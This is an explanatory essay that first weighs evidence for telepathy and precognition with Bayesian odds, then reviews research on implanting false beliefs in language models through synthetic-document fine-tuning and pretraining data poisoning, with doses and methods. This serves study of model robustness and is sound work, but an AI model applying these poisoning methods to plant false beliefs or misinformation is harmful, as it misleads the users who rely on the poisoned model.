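After participants in the first of these studies scored slightly below chance, the researchers predicted the same result for the second study and found it (p = 0.013). The third and largest study did not replicate it. Walleczek and colleagues think a false positive is the more plausible explanation, so even a preregistered result from a large, well-controlled study may not replicate.

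Other experiments from Bem's paper have failed to replicate. *Failing the Future* reports three failed attempts to replicate his test of whether studying words after a memory test improves recall on that test. Muhmenthaler, Dubravac and Meier (2022) repeated three of his experiments online with more than 2,000 people and found no precognition.

### How far a positive report should move a credence

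Bayes' theorem gives a way to put these results together. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Multiplying the odds of a claim before seeing the evidence (the prior odds) by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing it (the posterior odds). The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the prior odds that psi is real are 1 to 1,000,000, and a paper reports a Bayes factor of 10,000. Taken at face value, this result gives posterior odds of 1 to 100, or a credence of about 1%.

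But the reported Bayes factor compares psi with luck in a study that went exactly as described. What a reader or a model actually has is a report, and flawed methods or fraud could produce the same report. Suppose they would do so 5% of the time when psi is unreal. Even if psi would always produce the report when it is real, the most the report can be worth is

effective Bayes factor ≤ 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

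The posterior odds are then at most 20 in 1,000,000. Raising the reported Bayes factor to a billion would not change this limit. A larger sample makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't make fraud or a flawed design less likely.

The table shows the highest credence that one positive report can support. The percentages along the top show how often flaws or fraud would produce such a report if psi did not exist.

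| Prior odds | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 to 100 | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 17% | 67% | 95% |

Strict safeguards are valuable because they lower a study's error rate, which moves it to the right in this table. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% raises the limit tenfold.

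Wiseman and Watt provide some evidence on whether 5% is reasonable by comparing parapsychology experiments with and without preregistered hypotheses and analyses. The preregistered experiments supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, while the others supported 95 of 204, or 46.6%. If psi is unreal, the second figure suggests that loose methods produce positive results very often. However, these results only had to meet the ordinary threshold of significance. A report with a Bayes factor of 10,000 should be much rarer, so 5% may be too high for a single study.

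The estimated chance of a false result may be too low for a famous study, because people hear about the studies that worked. If 100 teams each have a 1% chance of producing a spectacular false result, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A reader can learn little from a spectacular report without knowing how many teams tried.

Proponents could point out that 16% is still well above the 5% false-positive rate that the usual threshold allows. Wiseman and Watt caution that registration does not prevent poor randomisation or sensory leakage, in which participants pick up the answer through ordinary senses. Of the 53 confirmatory studies on the register, 15 had posted no results, and failures may be more common among those.

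Cardeña's argument from accumulation can be expressed in numbers. If five independent reports each multiply the odds of a claim by 20, together they multiply the odds by 3.2 million, enough to turn odds of 1 to 1,000,000 into a credence of 76%. If the reports instead share a faulty method, the second adds much less than the first, and all five may be little stronger as evidence than one.

Failed replications should lower the odds too. Someone who put the odds that Bem's effect is real at 2 in 100,000 would divide them by 72 after the Transparent Psi Project, which leaves about 3 in 10 million. This update needs the same caution as before, because a null report can also be wrong. The full reduction applies only to the effect Bem described. A failed precognition experiment should lower credence in telepathy by less, because telepathy is a different claim.

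### The dispute over the prior

The table shows that the prior matters at least as much as the experiments. *Failing the Future* describes a reply in which Bem and his co-authors objected that their critics' priors were unrealistically low. In his original paper, Bem accepts that the lack of a theory of psi justifies demanding extraordinary evidence, but not rejecting all evidence in advance, since scientists have often discovered phenomena decades or centuries before they could explain them.

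This objection has some merit. A prior of 1 in a million implies that about one in a million such claims is true, and nobody has a record of a million comparable claims to check this against. Scholars have also disagreed widely about psi. Bem cites a 1979 survey of 1,100 American college professors in which 34% of the psychologists called psi impossible, compared with 2% of the other professors.

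Critics assign a low prior mainly because of physics. Walleczek and colleagues note that no accepted theory explains how a mind could get around the known laws of nature. The fact that casinos stay in business also supports a low prior. A roulette player who bets on red wins about 48.6% of the time on a single-zero wheel, and an advantage the size of Bem's would raise this to nearly 52%, enough to make money. A proponent could answer that Bem found the effect only with erotic pictures, but such a narrow ability is itself surprising.

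Reber and Alcock take the strongest position in *Why parapsychological claims cannot be true*, which summarizes their 2020 reply to Cardeña in *American Psychologist*. If "cannot" means a prior of exactly zero, no experiment could change it, because zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero. A model's credence should stay above zero, if only because people have sometimes been wrong about what physics allows.

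The Psychologist raises a different objection, that treating positive psi results as proof of broken methods makes sense only if you have already ruled psi out. But the error rate can be estimated without assuming anything about psi. Wiseman and Watt cite a comparison within mainstream psychology in which 44% of preregistered studies had a significant result, compared with 96% of the others. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses, but the gap is so large that ordinary research habits probably produce many false positives, whatever the subject.

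### Evidence that looked better in 1950

A well-informed reader in the mid-twentieth century could reasonably have given telepathy more credence than a reader today. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person by their answers. He considered telepathy quite a strong objection to the idea and wrote that the statistical evidence for it was "overwhelming". In his example, a telepathic man correctly names the suit of a hidden card 130 times out of 400, while the computer, guessing at random, gets perhaps 104 right. He suggested putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

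Turing did not name the experiments he had in mind. Hoogeveen and colleagues repeat the story that J. B. Rhine's American card-guessing tests had strengthened Turing's belief. His view was not especially eccentric. Moravec's *Ghosts among the philosophers* describes how seriously the subject was taken by some Cambridge philosophers, including C. D. Broad, twice president of the Society for Psychical Research.

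Some of the most impressive results of the period came from Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* describes his 1941–43 experiments with Basil Shackleton, who tried to name which of five animal cards a person in the next room was thinking of. Shackleton's guesses tended to match the card that came up next. The precautions looked thorough. Only the person with the cards knew their order, witnesses attended, and Soal's team posted copies of the completed score sheets to Broad. Soal later tested Gloria Stewart, who got 25% of more than 33,000 guesses right, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

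Stewart's score is more than 22 standard deviations above chance, too high to seriously attribute to luck, and it was the result of fraud. In 1960 it became known that a participant in one session had reported seeing Soal change 1s into 4s and 5s on the score sheets. In 1978, three years after Soal died, Betty Markwick found that the list of target cards repeated earlier sequences with extra digits inserted, nearly all of which were hits. She and Donald West later showed that most of the surviving score sheets from the Stewart experiments were altered copies, some with crudely imitated signatures.

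Suppose a reader in 1950 gave telepathy odds of 1 to 1,000 and thought there was only a 1% chance that error or fraud would produce results like Soal's. The effective Bayes factor would be at most 100, which would raise the odds to at most 1 to 10, a credence of about 9%. Once the manipulation was discovered, the results no longer supported telepathy, and the odds should have returned to 1 to 1,000. The case also justifies putting the chance of fraud above 1% for other experiments that relied on one person's honesty.

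Soal's reports and Turing's paper still have their original wording. A model trained on them should be able to report that the evidence impressed capable people in 1950, but its own confidence should reflect what investigators found later.

### An answer to "Is telepathy real?"

A useful answer should include a number, even though the number depends partly on the prior. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and a 5% error rate, the table gives at most 0.2%. The replication record pulls this down somewhat, while the number of positive ganzfeld studies pulls it up, so about 1 in 1,000 is defensible. Reber and Alcock would choose a much lower figure and Cardeña a much higher one. A model could answer like this:

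> Telepathy is probably not real. I would put the chance that it is at about 1 in 1,000, though that figure is a judgment, not a measurement. In ganzfeld experiments, people try to identify a picture or video that someone elsewhere is watching, and several meta-analyses report more correct answers than guessing would give. A 2018 review in *American Psychologist* concluded that the evidence for psychic abilities in general was comparable to that for accepted findings in psychology. Most scientists are not persuaded. The ganzfeld results depend on which studies a reviewer includes, and parapsychology experiments find much less support for their hypotheses when researchers register their plans in advance. A well-known 2011 experiment on sensing the future, a related claim, reported 53.1% correct guesses, where chance is 50%. A much larger replication, which the original researcher helped to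 design, found 49.89%. Some famous telepathy results from the 1940s were fraudulent. I would raise my estimate considerably if proponents and sceptics jointly designed a large telepathy experiment, it succeeded, and independent laboratories then got the same result.

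## How much false text does it take to change what a model believes?

A few thousand documents can make a language model believe a false claim that sounds plausible. A claim that contradicts basic science takes more documents, and the model may still reject it when questioned in certain ways. These results come mainly from experiments with little or no opposing text. Parapsychology papers probably have a weaker effect, because the training data also includes criticism of them.

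### How researchers implant a false claim

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. It then came up with ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them.

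Most of the experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. Slocum and colleagues mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because models trained on the synthetic documents alone tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that already worked as an assistant, to predict the next token in this mix, as in pretraining, without instructing it to believe anything.

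Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed and stated the claim clearly than on how realistic they looked. The apparent credibility of their sources made little difference, and warnings that a document was false weakened belief in only the least plausible claims. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but it was much less likely to apply the claim to related problems. If this carries over to real text, a long run of similar articles from one journal may teach a model to repeat a claim without applying it elsewhere.

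### Testing how deep a belief goes

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, usually one per model, and tested each in three ways. To see whether a model used a claim, they gave it tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly. A model trained on the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one.

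To challenge the implanted beliefs, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Most of the beliefs survived both challenges, and the models often defended them with details from the invented world. Extra reasoning did little to correct these beliefs. Qwen3-32B, which can reason in writing before it answers, switched positions in at most 10% of its reasoning traces.

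For internal representation, the researchers used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers and sorts statements into true and false. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then built a stricter probe for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. It searched for any consistent difference between the implanted falsehoods and true statements. The results varied by class of claim:

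| Class of claim | Example | Did the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
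| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Yes |

The result for recent events overstates the effect of training, because those claims were often plausible to the original model before it was trained on the synthetic documents. A probe's ability to detect a false claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected those words.

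Fine-tuning changed the model's beliefs more deeply than prompting did. For prompting, the researchers had another model write 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) to make each claim as convincing as possible, and used the best one. With that prompt, Llama applied most of the false claims in its work but often abandoned them when challenged. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a fine-tuned belief may be a role the model is playing, or may appear only in some contexts.

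### Why claims against basic science stay brittle

The false law of gravity is hard to instill because it has far more connections to what a model already knows than a false story about a golfer does. During pretraining, a model learns Newton's inverse-square law and much that depends on it, including orbits, tides and satellite launches. Under the false inverse-cube law, a planet could not keep a stable circular orbit. Forty thousand documents can teach the new exponent, but they can't cover every topic connected to gravity, and the model may return to Newton's law when asked about one they leave out.

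Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but some of their other results fit it. In one comparison, they kept the amount of training constant but replaced 40,000 distinct documents with 2,000 repeated ones. Belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in the more plausible claims barely fell. Egregious claims seem to require a greater variety of supporting documents.

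Telepathy probably belongs near the egregious end, since it conflicts with much of what a model learns about physics and the brain. An unverifiable report may conflict with very little. For example, a Victorian letter might describe a woman who saw her brother's figure in her bedroom on a particular night. Nothing else in the corpus is likely to mention that night, so a model has no competing account. It may come to believe the details almost as easily as those of an invented news event, even if it doesn't come to believe that the figure was a ghost.

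### Dose and prior plausibility

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, models usually gave the false answer to direct questions about subtle errors and false past events. Belief in egregious claims kept growing beyond 10,000 documents.

Five million tokens is about 0.00003% of FineWeb's 15 trillion, but that percentage understates the dose because the models were trained on these documents last and in a concentrated block. The same documents scattered through pretraining might have much less effect.

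The probability the model gave a false claim before fine-tuning helped predict how strongly it would believe the claim afterward. The researchers measured this probability with multiple-choice questions that included the false claim as an option. Across the 24 claims, it accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in the strength of the implanted belief on most tests (r² near 0.6). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well. A developer could use the same multiple-choice method to test fringe claims before adding an archive to a corpus, though 24 invented claims are a small basis for prediction.

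Larger models were no harder to mislead. The researchers implanted six of the claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and belief in the claims stayed level or rose with model size. Today's best models are far more capable than any of these, so the trend may not hold for them.

### False text mixed into pretraining

Fringe material normally reaches a model during pretraining, so experiments that add false text at that stage are more realistic. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make a model more likely to spread medical errors.

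The paper's supplement describes models with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters, the larger trained on about 105 billion tokens. Of that, 0.001% is about 1 million tokens, or 2,000 documents of the size Slocum and colleagues used. The similarity to the lowest effective dose in Slocum's study may be a coincidence, because Alber and colleagues looked for harmful statements across a medical topic and did not test how deeply a model held any single claim.

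Reviewers found the harm by reading hundreds of passages in which the models continued short openings, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "risks". The corrupted models still matched the clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, including MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. One likely reason is that an exam covers hundreds of topics, so errors on a few barely change the average. The exam questions are also multiple choice, so they don't test what the models write freely.

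Post-training does not necessarily repair this kind of damage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, with planted text making up 0.1% of the training data. In one experiment, the planted text was conversations in which an assistant either always preferred one product to another or gave false answers to factual comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. After post-training, the models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did.

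The conversations covered 100 comparisons, half of them factual, so each comparison would get about 1 million tokens if the tokens were split evenly. The conversations also closely resembled the test questions. A journal article arguing for telepathy is less similar to a user's question about telepathy, so the same number of tokens might have a smaller effect.

### When answers change more than decisions

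A model can rate a false answer as more probable than the correct one and still rarely give it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to two named capitals, and the false capital was more probable in 95.8–100% of comparisons. Because the test was limited to two names, it does not show how often the models would write the false capital in their own answers.

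Tian and Rizoiu also built a game to see how the false facts affected decisions. Each board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The researchers compared each model with a copy that had received the same amount of training on true statements. False training led the rule to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. The table gives five of the eight models:

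| Model | False capital preferred in direct comparison | Rise in false capital chosen in game (points) | Fall in correct choices in game (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 10.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The design of the game helps explain why Gemma lost 26.4 points of accuracy but chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. Only four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false capital usually needs three of those answers to win, so mixed answers may lead the rule to a third city. The rule does not explain everything, though. On a single separating question, the smallest model gave the answer that fits the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for models trained on true statements.

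The direct comparison can also miss a change. At half the dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice moved from the true capital to the false one. Its average margin in favour of the true capital had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log probability). Converted into a preference between the two names, that raises the false capital from about 1 in 100 million to

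1 ÷ (1 + e^0.15) ≈ 46%

A test that records only which answer ranks first would count these cases as unharmed.

Teaching the true fact again did not always repair the decisions. In one experiment, false statements about capitals replaced the true ones in training. Further training on the true capitals restored the right preference in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never seen the false statements reached 88.4% after the same correction. When Tian and Rizoiu instead added false statements beside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Most real corpora contain both versions of a disputed claim, so the second result is probably more relevant.

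Tian and Rizoiu also trained a Qwen3.5 model on real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that New South Wales police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The training data included 100 passages based on the posts, which made up about 4,500 of the run's 256,000 tokens. After training, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

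That dose is at least 200 times smaller than the one Slocum and colleagues needed. A smaller dose may have been enough because the story was plausible and the model had perhaps learned little about the real figures. The test was also easier, since the model only had to assert the claim, not use and defend it. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of them. A model trained on psychical research might similarly treat a ghost story as confirmed by witnesses even if it can't reproduce the names and dates.

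### Damage to unrelated judgments

False training can also affect judgments that have nothing to do with the implanted claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They then measured how probable a model found it that various things were real. Their score is

separation = average probability of "real" for 24 real things − average for 24 fictional things

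A score of 1 means that the model separates the two groups perfectly, and 0 means that it cannot tell them apart. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and new ones, such as the "Ondari River", which the model could not have read about. Fine-tuning on a single false fact made the model worse at telling the groups apart, while its scores on three general benchmarks stayed within noise.

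Results from internal probes on small Llama models are consistent with this. Fine-tuning the models on a false claim moves the probes' scores for plain truths and plain falsehoods closer together.

Such blurring can worsen calibration without affecting accuracy. Suppose a model gives every true statement in a test a credence of 0.98 and every false one 0.02. Its expected calibration error is 0.02. If training moves these credences to 0.90 and 0.10, the error rises to 0.10 and the Brier score rises from 0.0004 to 0.01. Accuracy stays at 100%, because the model still puts every statement on the correct side of 0.5.

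It is less clear that falsehood causes the blurring. Training the small Llama models on mathematics problems also brought their probe scores for truths and falsehoods closer together. Tian and Rizoiu's results show that comparing a model only with its original version can be misleading. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower than the original on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but only 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on true capitals. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the extra training, whether the capitals were true or false.

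How the false text is presented also seems to matter. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model on documents about roughly 1,000 claims, most of them false, and put each claim in the prompt before its documents. They also included some true claims and ordinary conversations. This model kept most of its ability to separate real things from fictional ones, even though it was trained on far more false claims.

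### When true and false versions compete

Most of these experiments gave the model little or no text on the other side. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the mixture. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 well-known facts, some of it giving the right answer and the rest a plausible wrong one, such as the tiger as the fastest animal. With 10% false text, the models gave the wrong answer 5–9% of the time. With half, the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from half upwards, which does not match these results.)

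The share of unclear answers changed little, so the models mostly went from right to wrong without becoming more hesitant. That is bad for calibration, because hesitation would have warned the user. The changes also tended to come suddenly, after long stretches of training in which the preference stayed the same, so a developer who checked a model partway through might see no sign that a belief was about to change.

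With equal amounts of true and false text, the models still favoured the truth. They had learned the right answers before the experiment began, which gave the truth an advantage. But *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a similar preference in models trained from scratch on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

The true text in Churina and colleagues' experiment only repeated the right answer, whereas a sceptical review of a telepathy experiment describes the experiment and explains what went wrong. None of these studies measured how many favourable papers one such review can offset. To find out, researchers could pretrain several models on the same corpus, varying the numbers of telepathy papers and rebuttals separately, and compare the resulting credences.

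Some fringe claims have few rebuttals, like the magnet-therapy claim that none of the models in Jia and colleagues' study denied. A model may come to believe such an obscure claim from very little text.

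## Why do models usually favour the true answer, and when does that fail?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true, yet pretrained models usually favour true answers. They seem to learn which kinds of author tend to be right, and scattered errors are harder to predict than the truth. Neither mechanism protects much against a false doctrine whose authors write well and agree with each other.

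### A test built around common misconceptions

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely in a model's training text. For example, GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. A model that predicts human writing more accurately should repeat such claims more often, so larger models could be less truthful.

The 2021 results fitted this prediction. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the 817 questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model scored 17% lower than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The 58% understates how truthful GPT-3 was in ordinary use,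 because the researchers selected 437 of the questions by discarding candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly.

The trend with size has since disappeared. In January 2025, TruthfulQA's creators released a version with one true and one false answer per question. The post, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, reports that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models. Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee (2025), in *KatotohananQA*, tested seven models on this version. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the true answer 97.9% of the time and GPT-5 97.7%. The seven models averaged 98% on questions about the paranormal, but only 76% in the "misinformation" category. Some did much worse in Filipino than in English. DeepSeek V3 fell from 85% to 57%, while GPT-5 scored the same in both. Results also vary between models and perhaps between test formats. In *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026), the highest TruthfulQA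 score among the five models compared was 81.6, for the paper's own 35-billion-parameter model.

High scores on the two-answer test call for some caution. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations, without access to the question. It separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negation was the most useful feature, since the right response to a misconception is often some form of "no". The older multiple-choice version was even easier to exploit. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without the question. Such shortcuts don't explain a score of 97%, but the questions have been public since 2021 and may have been in the models' training data. The scores are good evidence that recent models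 rarely favour famous misconceptions in English, but much weaker evidence about how they treat an obscure claim from a parapsychology journal.

Part of the improvement comes from post-training. According to the 2025 post, models with only pretraining score well below chat models of similar general ability. But post-training can't correct each false claim individually, so it must rely on some distinction the model has already learned.

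### Answering as a reliable author would

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this distinction is between kinds of author. A model predicts text better if it infers who is likely to be writing. Reliable authors on different subjects may share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, so the model can group them into one "truthful persona". Given a new question, it infers a persona from the context and answers as that sort of author would.

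The researchers tested this on Alpaca, an early assistant model. Before Alpaca began writing an answer, a probe of its internal activations could predict somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. The researchers also trained Alpaca on true answers to most of the questions in TruthfulQA, then tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. Human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32% before the training. When Alpaca was trained on false answers instead, they rated 7% truthful.

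As Joshi and colleagues note, Alpaca may have learned the shortcut of saying "no" more often. On 83 questions from another test of misconceptions, training on true answers raised its score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads between topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

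An experiment with invented arithmetic gives a clearer test, because the researchers controlled which authors told the truth. Each line of training text named an author and gave one equation. Each of the four operators had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one was subtraction, "3 op 2" equalled 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Authors A and B nearly always used the true meanings, and author C nearly always used the false ones. Four more authors, D to G, used only three of the operators in the training text. The model predicted that author G, who was truthful on all three, would also be truthful on the fourth, and that the untruthful author D would get it wrong.

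The researchers then removed the personas by making A, B and C each truthful about a different pair of operators, with little overlap. Every true meaning still appeared in the training text, but the model now predicted that G, its most truthful author, would be wrong about the fourth operator, because it copied the author whose record most resembled G's. For the model to favour the true answer, the corpus had to contain that answer and the same authors had to be right about many things.

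Probes on the model with personas could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever author it was imitating. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected one. If large models do the same, post-training may mostly change which answer they select. A model whose usual answer is that telepathy isn't real could then still produce a believer's answer when a question is worded as a believer would word it.

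Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show why a model would keep track of truthfulness at all. Suppose each passage contains two claims, and either both are true or both are filled in at random from a very large set of answers. Recognising which kind of passage it is reading then improves the model's prediction of the second claim. If ρ is the share of true passages, the saving is

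saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

The saving is one bit when half the passages are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Some indirect evidence suggests that false text clusters in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events mentioned in the same news article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. The evidence is indirect because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is correct.

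Style can make fringe text look reliable. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 fictional people, with contradictory versions written in different styles. The model favoured facts from scientific-report versions over novel-style ones in 62% of comparisons, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 60%. If these preferences carry over, a model would favour a telepathy paper in a journal over a witness's letter whose scan is full of OCR errors. The effect is modest, though, and neither version of each biography was true.

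### The same problem, solved correctly and wrongly

The persona hypothesis relies on clues about the author. *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines what happens without them. The paper describes small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In the scattered-error corpus, the wrong solution contains a one-off slip, such as giving 2x + 11. In the coherent-error corpus, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type follow one false rule. Here the rule is to multiply only the first term in the brackets, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5.

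In the revised version of the paper, the main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(false)]

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-making procedure could have produced for that problem. Half of the training solutions are correct, so a model that just matched the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%. Only a score above 50% is clear evidence that the model favours the true answer.

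When the errors were scattered, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which tends to make a text more probable, so these shares don't show that the models preferred the false rule. With solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

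The preference for correct answers over scattered errors is fairly robust to adding more errors. When each problem came with one correct solution and four different wrong ones, matching frequencies would give the correct solutions 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave them 36%. Smaller models' preferences are harder to determine because the measure reads too low for them. Their shares on the main corpus were below 50% even with scattered errors, but in a related check, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64% after training on a corpus with no errors, when it should have scored close to 100%.

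Krestnikov repeated the comparison with larger models and new test problems. The table gives the share for correct solutions, with 50% again the value for matching frequencies:

| Training text | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half correct, half scattered errors | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| Half correct, half one false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| All correct | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

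The advantage is only about six points, even against scattered errors. Much of real models' truthfulness must therefore come from other sources, such as true text outnumbering false text, clues about authors, and post-training.

### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the preference

The paper's first version, from March 2026, relied mainly on pair accuracy, which is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to a single wrong one. This measure can mislead because scattered errors split the probability of being wrong among many answers.

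Suppose a problem has one correct solution and five equally likely wrong ones, and a model only matches the frequencies in its training data. If half the solutions in that data are correct, the model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 10%. The correct solution is then five times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the wrong ones together are as likely as the correct one. A consistent false rule allows only one wrong solution, which would get the full 50%.

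At 86 million parameters, the model ranked the correct solution higher in 87.4% of the pairs. The correct solution received 77.6% of the probability when compared with one wrong solution, but only 59.0% when compared with all of them. The simpler tests overstated the preference by a factor of three to four. The same problem could affect any benchmark that pairs a true answer with one false answer, including the two-answer version of TruthfulQA. If a misconception has several popular variants, a model may rank the truth above each of them and still give the false answers more total probability.

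### Compression is no longer the explanation

Krestnikov originally explained the results by compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space. One correct rule describes thousands of solutions compactly, while thousands of unrelated mistakes have to be stored one by one. A consistent false rule is as compact as the correct one, so compression should favour neither.

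The compression account predicts that the preference for truth should grow as the false system takes more information to describe. In an experiment that mixed up to ten false rules, pair accuracy rose from about 47% to 88%, as predicted, but the correct solutions' share of the probability fell from 48% to 39%. In another, the rule used between 1 and 64 stored numbers, and the share did not rise as more numbers were stored. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows with description length, and now treats compression as one interpretation of the remaining results.

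The revised paper's explanation is predictability instead. In one test, each wrong product was the right product plus a number from a fixed table of ten. The last digit of one factor determined which number was added. Models could learn this pattern, and the share of correct solutions fell to 43–45%. The share was 48–49% when the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, and 55–57% when the choice was random.

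The models may only have become less sure of the correct answers, so these results do not prove that they came to prefer the false pattern. Against the specific wrong answer that the pattern gave, the correct one still held about 65% of the probability. In one unexplained exception, a single-rule error made in a different way from the others left the correct answer above 50% at every model size tested. A consistent false rule evidently does not always do as well as the truth.

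### From false arithmetic to fringe doctrine

No experiment has yet tested whether this contrast holds for real fringe writing, so what follows is an inference. Astrology probably resembles a coherent error. Astrology writers use the same terms and cite the same books, and a person's star sign largely determines how they describe that person's character. Homeopathy also has rules that give an answer for almost any substance. A model can learn such rules from some documents and use them to predict others.

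When fringe sources cite each other, they repeat the same claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open models preferred claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. They put the claims in the prompt, so repetition in training data may have a different effect.

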